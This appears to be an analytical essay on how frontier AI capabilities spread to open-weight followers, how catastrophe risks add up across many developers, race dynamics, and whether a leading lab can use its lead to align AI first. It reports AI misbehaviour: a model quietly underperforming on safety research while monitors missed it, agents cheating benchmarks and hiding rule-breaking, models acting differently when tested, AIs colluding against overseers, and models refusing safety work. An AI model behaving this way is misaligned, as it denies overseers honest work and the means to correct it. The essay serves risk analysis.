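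Developers also sometimes disclose information deliberately. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

AI that does research will change how fast methods spread by this route, but it isn't obvious whether they will spread faster or slower. If fewer people understand the leader's methods, followers will learn less by hiring the leader's staff. But followers will also have research AI, and a method is easier to rediscover when a few thousand copies of a model can try variations on it overnight.

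### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when the leaders first reached a follower's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that covers many kinds of task and puts models from different years on one scale. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, became available on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December there was still no better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released and then drops, so any single figure depends partly on when it was measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

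In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, did as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

One reason for the difference is that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch AI took its measurement. Another is that an average over many skills can hide a weakness in one of them. Epoch found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind on its general index from January to May 2026, but about seven months behind on a test of spatial reasoning that used photographs of IKEA furniture.

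The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and open-weight developers appear to gain more from this. If so, an estimate of three months probably understates their lag on work that no public test covers.

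All of these lags are much shorter than the waits in the cost table. If the cost of a capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by only about 36 percent in three months and 65 percent in seven. If falling costs were the only route, a follower three months behind would need almost two-thirds of the leader's training budget. Some followers can afford that, and distillation, hiring and published research reduce what the others need to spend.

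The formula also gives the time until somebody with a hundredth or a thousandth of the leader's budget can train an equivalent model, whereas the open-weight lag is the time until one well-funded follower trains one and publishes it. Everyone else can then use the published model instead of training their own. A programmer who would have had to wait 3.9 years and spend $1 million can download it after three months. The spread of dangerous capabilities therefore depends much more on the capable follower most willing to publish its model than on the average follower.

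The gap between a leader and its closest rival may be even smaller. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August, so the three-point difference probably represents less than two months of progress. The actual lead may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

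### What a lag means when progress is fast

If capability doubles every T months, a developer L months behind the leader trails by a factor of 2^(L/T). Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time for METR's time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lag is a factor of about 1.8, and a seven-month lag is a factor of about 3.9. If the leader's model can do tasks that would take a skilled person 24 hours, a model three months behind can do tasks of about 13 hours, and one seven months behind, about 6 hours.

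These factors stay the same if growth is steady, but they increase if growth accelerates and the lag in months doesn't shrink. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, a three-month lag would be a factor of 3.2, and a seven-month lag would be a factor of nearly 15. Followers would be much weaker relative to the leader, even if they were the same number of months behind as before. Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that a 4.4-month lag amounted to a factor of 1.74, but it used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With METR's newer doubling time, the same lag is a factor of 2.3.

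This helps a leader that wants to use its AI to defend against weaker models, but it doesn't make the weaker models harmless. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A model four times as capable would not help the victims of such an attack unless somebody had used it to protect them.

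### Whether the gap is widening

The lag of open-weight models hasn't changed much when measured in months. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and an average of four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity it may have shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The stronger evidence for a widening gap is that the leaders appear to be speeding up.

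Some of this evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

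This speedup may be partly a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up to where it should have been, and the curve will flatten again. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, without claiming to know that it is right. Anthropic's record somewhat supports a milder reading. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026 if its unreleased models are included. The later rate is more than twice the earlier one, but far less than seven times it.

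Loss is also an unreliable guide to what finished models can do, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Kaplan considers this omission one of the main drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. Capability indexes don't show an acceleration similar in size to the sevenfold one in OpenAI's loss, so that figure shouldn't be read as a sevenfold acceleration in capability.

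Three unreleased models in Anthropic's disclosures are more direct evidence. They date from August, September and November 2026 and scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's index. The last two scored higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, which scored 179.4. Raschka's lags leave out this private lead because they count from public releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka used. If it would also equal Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's index, where Fable 5.1 scored 174.6, then it is about 5 points behind the best Claude model the public can use and about 12 points behind the best one inside the company. Kimi's developer may also have better unreleased models, but the public can't use those either.

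A leader's private models are especially important if they speed up its research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that this is already happening. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. A follower with worse research AI would get a smaller boost and fall further behind until it got a better model, for example through theft or a release.

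The same data have a less alarming explanation. In a comment added later to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, rather than the whole frontier accelerating twice. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had adopted about a year earlier. If so, it was itself an example of diffusion. Open-weight developers could speed up in the same way once they master the technique, and Anthropic's growing lead over them would be temporary.

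The two explanations predict different lags over the next year or so. If a technique caused the acceleration, followers should speed up too, and their lag in months should stay about the same. If the leaders' own AI caused it, followers will get a comparable boost only when they have comparable AI. By then the leaders will have something better, so the lag should start to grow. The lags measured so far fit the first explanation somewhat better, but most of them predate the newest internal models.

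## What happens if powerful AI spreads before it is aligned

If the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, several companies and governments will soon have similarly powerful AI. Suppose none has solved alignment but all are careful, so that each has only a 5 percent chance of catastrophically losing control of its AI. The chance that they all avoid catastrophe is then much lower than 95 percent.

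### How small risks add up

If n developers each have a probability p of a catastrophic failure, and the failures are independent, then all of them avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer's risk p is 5 percent, the total risk is about 40 percent with ten developers and about 92 percent with fifty. To keep the total at 5 percent with fifty developers, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.1 percent.

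Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that each more powerful model is a new chance for alignment to fail. If ten developers each release four models, and each model carries an independent 1 percent risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 33 percent.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, apply the same formula to the parts of a single AI deployment and call it naive. One doubtful assumption is that AIs would fail independently. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their AIs may go wrong in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate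 models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend heavily on how similar one expects independent models to be. These errors are also very different from attempts to take over the world, but they are a reason to doubt that alignment failures would be fully independent.

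Correlation between developers' failures lowers the total risk. If either all fifty developers fail or none do, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent instead of 92 percent. But if they all fail, there is no aligned AI to help.

Developers also won't all be equally careful. If nine of them have a 1 percent risk and the tenth has a 41 percent risk, the average is still 5 percent, but the total risk is 46 percent. Without the tenth developer, it would be 9 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Somebody might also release unaligned AI on purpose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an open-source project that turned GPT-4 into an agent called ChaosGPT a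 month after the model came out. The agent was instructed to "destroy humanity", and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets.

ChaosGPT was harmless because it was weak, and most of those 72 projects couldn't have caused a catastrophe either. The n in the formula should include only developers whose AI could overcome the defences of its time. That number grows as capabilities spread and shrinks as defences improve.

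Some catastrophes might have no single culprit, a risk the formula leaves out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a case in which one group deploys a powerful system that is safe only because it lacks some key ability, and the system becomes dangerous when combined with another group's work. Each group could truthfully report that its own product had passed every test.

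### How a race affects precautions

The formula treats p as fixed, but developers who fear losing a race may take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

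A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's win is as bad to it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by being the only one to change its safety level.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so each team has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It loses ε/n, because the chance of disaster rises by ε in the 1/n of cases where it wins. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, and therefore less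 likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

If teams know every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
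|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both usually make disaster more likely here. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

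More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities tends to increase the danger. Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, although knowing everybody's can be safer than knowing only one's own if μ and enmity (e) are both low. By this logic, OpenAI publishing its record of pretraining loss could make a race more dangerous, unless the openness also reduces enmity.

In this model only the winner's precautions matter, because the race ends when somebody wins. If the other teams carry on and build their own AI, competition raises the risk by increasing both p, each developer's chance of failure, and the number of developers. If a race among ten developers doubled p from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of them fails would rise from 40 to 65 percent.

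### When governments would rather stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a government must fear catastrophe before it should prefer to stop racing. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states; if it paused, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. The state that is ahead is more likely to win, but either state can improve its chances by racing while the other pauses.

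Four "worlds" are possible, depending on what the states do. The examples below are calculated from the paper's formulas, with W = 1 (the winner takes all) and σ = 0.1 (little uncertainty about the technology).

| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | States are level, C is below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | States are level, C is between 1.6 and 8.9 |
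| Safe Harmony | Both pause | States are level, C is above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Leader is ahead by 0.2, C is 2 |

A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier. With W = 0.7, the two thresholds for level states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. At σ = 0.2 and W = 1, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

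These conditions don't seem demanding if catastrophe could mean extinction, which is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and one that put the risk of racing at 1 percent instead of 15 would prefer a mutual pause only if C were at least about 3.8. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited but growing room for a moratorium, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety.

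The "pause" in their model is rather generous, because a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then completely safe. Pausing is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. The model also has only two states and ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. They defer to later work the case where the loser carries on, which is the case that matters most once AI has spread.

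Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could also lead to war. AI could speed up military decisions until leaders have little time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. And a state that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence and worry that American talk of a race could start one.

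One hopeful proposal is to share safety research, even with rivals. No state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. If a shared method cut every developer's risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure among ten developers would fall from 40 percent to about 10. But a hidden flaw in the method would affect everyone who used it.

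### Whether aligned AI could defend the world

If some developers succeed in aligning their AIs, the world could have both aligned and unaligned AIs of similar strength. The aligned ones might keep the others in check, so one failure would not be enough for a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed this problem in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, and Rendall and colleagues cite him among those who warn that AI could favour attackers.

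The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why the aligned AIs might lose. An AI that obeys its owners must also obey the law, or its owners will be liable. An unaligned AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. A defender that finds such a copy on a private company's computers may be unable to remove it without the company's permission or a police force with the power to act. If the unaligned AI breaks no laws until it is too strong to stop, perhaps nobody will have the authority to intervene in time. The defenders have legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities, which could outweigh these disadvantages.

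Defenders must also protect every area at once. If an AI could take over by succeeding in any one of five areas, such as hacking or biological weapons, and the defence in each is 95 percent reliable, all five hold only 77 percent of the time. Adding layers of defence in each area would help a great deal. If there are three layers and each independently misses a fifth of attacks, fewer than 1 percent get through. But extra layers against hacking don't make up for a missing layer against engineered viruses.

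Some areas look worse for defenders than others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that attackers have the advantage in biology, because developing a cure takes longer than creating and releasing a pathogen. They say the same of critical infrastructure, where software can go years or decades without security fixes because the system can't be switched off or its maker has gone out of business. The balance in cybersecurity generally is less clear. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side without judging which has the overall advantage.

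### Reasons to expect less danger

A world with many imperfect AIs may get warnings before it gets a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues replace the naive formula with one for the chance that an AI succeeds in causing a catastrophe before people catch one trying:

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, a 45 percent chance of being caught, and a 50 percent chance of failing unnoticed. If everybody shuts down their AI the first time anyone catches an attempt, the total risk that one succeeds is at most 10 percent, however many developers there are. The naive formula, which ignores the shutdown, gives 92 percent for fifty developers each facing one attempt.

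Unaligned AIs may also have to act early. The Existential Risk Observatory quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that a model expecting to be replaced within months can't wait until it is sure of winning. If it acts at the first opportunity, it will probably fail, and people will learn from the attempt.

Even an AI that people can't control might have reasons to leave them alive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans but wants zinc, which humans own. If humans can punish theft without using too many resources, it will trade. If they can't punish theft but can move some production to a rival superintelligence's territory, it will take only part of the zinc so that they stay. If there is no rival, it may still tax people rather than take everything, because people who lose everything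 produce less.

The condition for restraint is the same with or without a rival. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period if it does so, and T what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share. It holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5. An AI that expects to exist for thousands of years might easily be that patient. Thompson therefore warns against training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure.

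He argues that even if an AI can rob people only once, they can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI doesn't care about the future.

This argument depends on the AI continuing to need human workers. Suppose it could take everything and then run the mines with robots, getting 70 in each later period. Then s is greater than T, and no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. Thompson replies that people would still have a comparative advantage, so the AI would do better to leave mining to them and spend its time on more valuable work. But people need land, food and energy, and the AI might get more from those resources by giving them to machines. For an AI that needs nothing from humans, he suggests paying it to limit the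 harm it does, but he doesn't explain what it would want as payment. Even his better outcomes are bleak. He calls the AI that taxes humanity a "rational autocrat" and applies the same reasoning to one that enslaves humanity.

### Detection, collusion and recovery

The optimistic case depends on people catching a dangerous AI before one succeeds, and there is some evidence that they can. OpenAI and METR both published reports in August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. If the cleverest AIs wait while clumsier ones get caught, the record of failed attempts will make the danger look smaller than it is.

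Using AIs to monitor other AIs helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A company that buys its monitor from a different developer may therefore get less independent scrutiny than it expects.

If the AIs collude, having many of them may be no protection at all. The unaligned AIs in *AI 2027* and in CFG's "Loss of control" make deals with one another, and collusion would also remove the competition between rivals in Thompson's model. The AIs might not need to be superintelligent to win. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could do it if they outnumbered people and coordinated against them. But coordinating secretly is hard because an AI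 looking for allies has to send messages, and a human overseer can read them or pose as another AI and ask about the plan. These methods work better against AIs from rival developers than against thousands of copies of one model, which might reach the same decision without discussing it.

Recovery depends partly on the kind of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), which is about banks, finds that AI that detects and responds to trouble helps with reversible losses, but that irreversible losses have to be prevented. The same seems true of harm from unaligned AI. If unaligned AIs shut down a few hospitals' computers, people can restore the systems and fix the fault that let the AIs in, but they can't recover this way from an engineered pandemic that kills most people.

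Recovery also depends on whether people can act on a warning. The 10 percent ceiling in the earlier example holds only if every developer stops after the first caught attempt. If only the developer that caught it stops, the other forty-nine continue and the total risk rises back towards 92 percent. One company can switch off all of its own AI in an afternoon, but fifty rivals in a dozen countries would need an agreement. Even if they reached an agreement, copies of an open-weight model would keep running on other people's computers.

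## How a leading developer could use its lead to align AI first

The leading developer could align its AI while it is still ahead, then use that AI to protect everyone against less careful developers. This works only if the lead is long enough. How long it must be depends on how much alignment work remains and how quickly AI can help do it.

### The deployment problem

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the leader's dilemma, which he called the deployment problem. A company on the verge of building very powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe by hurrying, but if it waits, somebody less careful may build it first and cause one anyway. Karnofsky compared this to racing through a minefield where one mine endangers all the runners.

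He hoped that careful developers could together stay strong enough to contain careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by limiting the damage. If careful developers stopped building AI altogether, they would probably lose that strength.

Karnofsky worked through the problem in a "nearcast", which assumes that the important events happen in a world much like today's. In this scenario, a fictional company called Magma could, within a year, build AI capable of transforming the world. It then has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. The scenario also includes an international agency that watches for dangerous projects.

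At first Magma has no AI it can trust with important work. It does alignment research, protects its model weights from theft and makes deals with other careful companies. For example, if two rivals own shares in each other, both gain whichever wins, so each has less reason to cut corners on safety. Once Magma is confident that some of its AI is both powerful and safe, it uses that AI to protect against other people's AI. Magma's AI might fix security holes before a rogue system finds them, help governments detect dangerous projects, and research how to align its successors. Safe systems in wide use would also compete with unaligned ones for money and allies. Karnofsky's end goal was safe technology that is broadly available, with the same governments in charge as before.

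Magma has to decide what to tell its competitors. It should keep its weights secret and publish methods that make AI safer, but the right choice is less clear for much of what it knows. A demonstration of a dangerous capability might persuade careful companies to slow down and careless ones to hurry. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell. Karnofsky suggested sharing some of this information only with careful developers, but he left open how to identify them.

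If containment seemed about to fail, he thought governments might have to suppress dangerous projects by force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy AI with a real chance of being misaligned if a rival was about to deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for this, since any company will be inclined to believe the world is better off if it goes first.

### How much time is enough

Let W be the alignment work that remains, in years at the pace of human researchers, and let s be the speed-up from using AI researchers. L is the lead, and P is any further pause that rivals agree to. The leader finishes in time if

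W/s ≤ L + P

If five years of alignment work remain and AI speeds it up tenfold, the work takes six months. A developer with a three-month lead would need either a twentyfold speed-up or rivals willing to pause for the other three months. A pause that only the leader observes doesn't add time, because it uses up the lead.

The table shows the speed-up that the leader needs for different amounts of work and time.

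| Time available (L + P) | 1 year of work | 5 years of work | 20 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12× | 60× | 240× |
| 3 months | 4× | 20× | 80× |
| 6 months | 2× | 10× | 40× |
| 18 months | None | 3.3× | 13× |

These figures are optimistic because AI won't speed up every part of the work equally. Some experiments take a fixed time to run, and somebody has to read the results and decide whether to believe them. If a fraction f of the work can't go any faster, the total time is

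W × [f + (1 − f)/s]

Suppose the leader has five years of alignment work to do, and AI makes it ten times faster except for a fraction f that it can't speed up. If f is 10 percent, the work takes more than eleven months, instead of the six it would take if AI could speed up all of it. Even infinitely fast AI would leave six months of work. To finish in three months, the leader would need f to be below 5 percent.

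It also matters when the leader stops to do this work. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says he would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and release their superintelligence just before the others overtook them.

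Alexander wants them to do this with AI just short of superintelligence because that AI would be the most useful for research. Six months with AI that doubles the pace of research produces a year's worth of work, while a tenfold speedup produces five years' worth. But an AI that can speed up research tenfold is also better at deceiving the people who check its work. The companies would have to stop at the right point without knowing exactly where it is, and Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous.

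### How much work remains

Nobody has a good estimate of W. Some people who work on alignment think it is close to zero. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, almost any lead would be long enough. But the Transformer article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and that many more are coming.

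Each more capable generation of AI also has its own W, so the leader has to meet the condition again each time. If a company aligns one model in two months and then immediately builds a much stronger one, it has to start aligning again with its rivals two months closer.

### What AI researchers can already do

AI can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research and proposed ways to train the model. Each attempt used about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and build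 on the best methods for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of tests mattered because improving a model's score on just one benchmark didn't lead to improvements elsewhere.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to each researcher.

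This isn't enough to estimate s. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, because the researchers couldn't iterate on their ideas and their first drafts were compared with the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also chose faults that human-built benchmarks can measure, which they contrast with problems such as supervising an AI whose work is too difficult for people to judge. If problems like that make up half of a five-year programme and AI doesn't help with them, two and a half years of work remain even if AI does the other half instantly.

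Other tests suggest that AI is better at investigating a question than at choosing one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power they needed for their experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the problems were fixed in advance, so the models didn't have to choose them. They were also typical of frontier AI development, so skill at them would speed up work on capabilities too. If the leader's rivals have similar models, L shrinks as s grows.

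Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) got less encouraging results in *TASTE*, where they asked models to compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would score 77 percent. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

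With only 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so the rerun doesn't show that newer models have worse judgement. But it does suggest that progress on other skills hasn't carried over to judging proposals. If models can't tell good proposals from bad ones, people have to choose what a thousand AI researchers work on, and that human work becomes part of f.

### Whether anyone can trust the results

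AI can speed up alignment research only if it tries to help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help. Refusals slow the work, but researchers know when they happen, which may not be true of sabotage.

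In November 2026, OpenAI reported a more worrying problem in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and the company's monitors mostly missed this. It did better on similar tasks when OpenAI presented them as capabilities research. A leader with such a model could think it had a tenfold speed-up, plan its pause accordingly and find out too late that much of the work was poor.

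Agents can also cheat to get better scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents submitted the same method repeatedly, hoping for a lucky score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid that they had broken a rule. The researchers could catch this because they knew the rules and had access to the code. Cheating would be harder to catch if the task were to write a convincing argument that a superintelligence is safe.

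Even an honest AI could produce research with errors that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. If people and AI find no solution, the developer at least knows that it has failed, but an apparent solution with a serious error would lead it to go ahead with false confidence. The paper argues that this second outcome is likely because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and people and AIs may overlook the same errors.

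Producing alignment research faster doesn't help reviewers tell which of it works. Suppose an AI proposes a hundred alignment methods, of which ten work. Reviewers approve all ten, but also a tenth of the other ninety, so nine of the nineteen approved methods don't work. If the AI proposes a thousand methods of the same quality, the reviewers have ten times as much to read, and nearly half of what they approve still doesn't work. Better ways of checking alignment research may therefore be worth more to a leading developer than faster ways of producing it.

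### What Anthropic appears to be doing

Anthropic is the company most often discussed as a possible example of this strategy. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer the company's plan from its behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use up its lead on alignment research, and build superintelligence to gamble on a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

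CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but gives several arguments for it. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few other people have a complete plan for it. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If the risk of misalignment were negligible, the strategy might even be the best available.

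One of CA23's main objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be short, perhaps less than a month. Public scores are consistent with this, since they put Anthropic's best released model less than two months ahead of OpenAI's. In one month, even a tenfold speed-up would produce only ten months' worth of alignment research. Alexander's joint pause would help, because if every company ahead of the best Chinese open-weight developer took part, the relevant lead would be about three months, or somewhat more if the companies' private models are further ahead than their public ones. Three months would still be only half of what the five-year example requires.

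In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which he wants Anthropic to adopt good practices that its competitors then have to copy. He says this is not a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

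In both accounts, Anthropic should be at or near the front of the race, but for different reasons. CA23 interprets the lead as a way to end the race, while Amodei describes it as a way to influence the other racers. Most of what Anthropic has done so far fits both accounts. The clearest test would come if Anthropic had AI strong enough for a pivotal act, but it would be better to know which account is right before then.

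Amodei also asks for more time. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show how alignment can go wrong, so he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He still considers stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

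An extra eighteen months would make the condition much easier to meet, since a speed-up of 3.3 times would then be enough to do five years of work. Acting alone, Anthropic has promised much shorter delays. It will delay its next big training run by at least six weeks, and after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

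In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that AI passes the point of no return after six more generations. The 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, which he considers absurdly little compared with not building such an AI at all.

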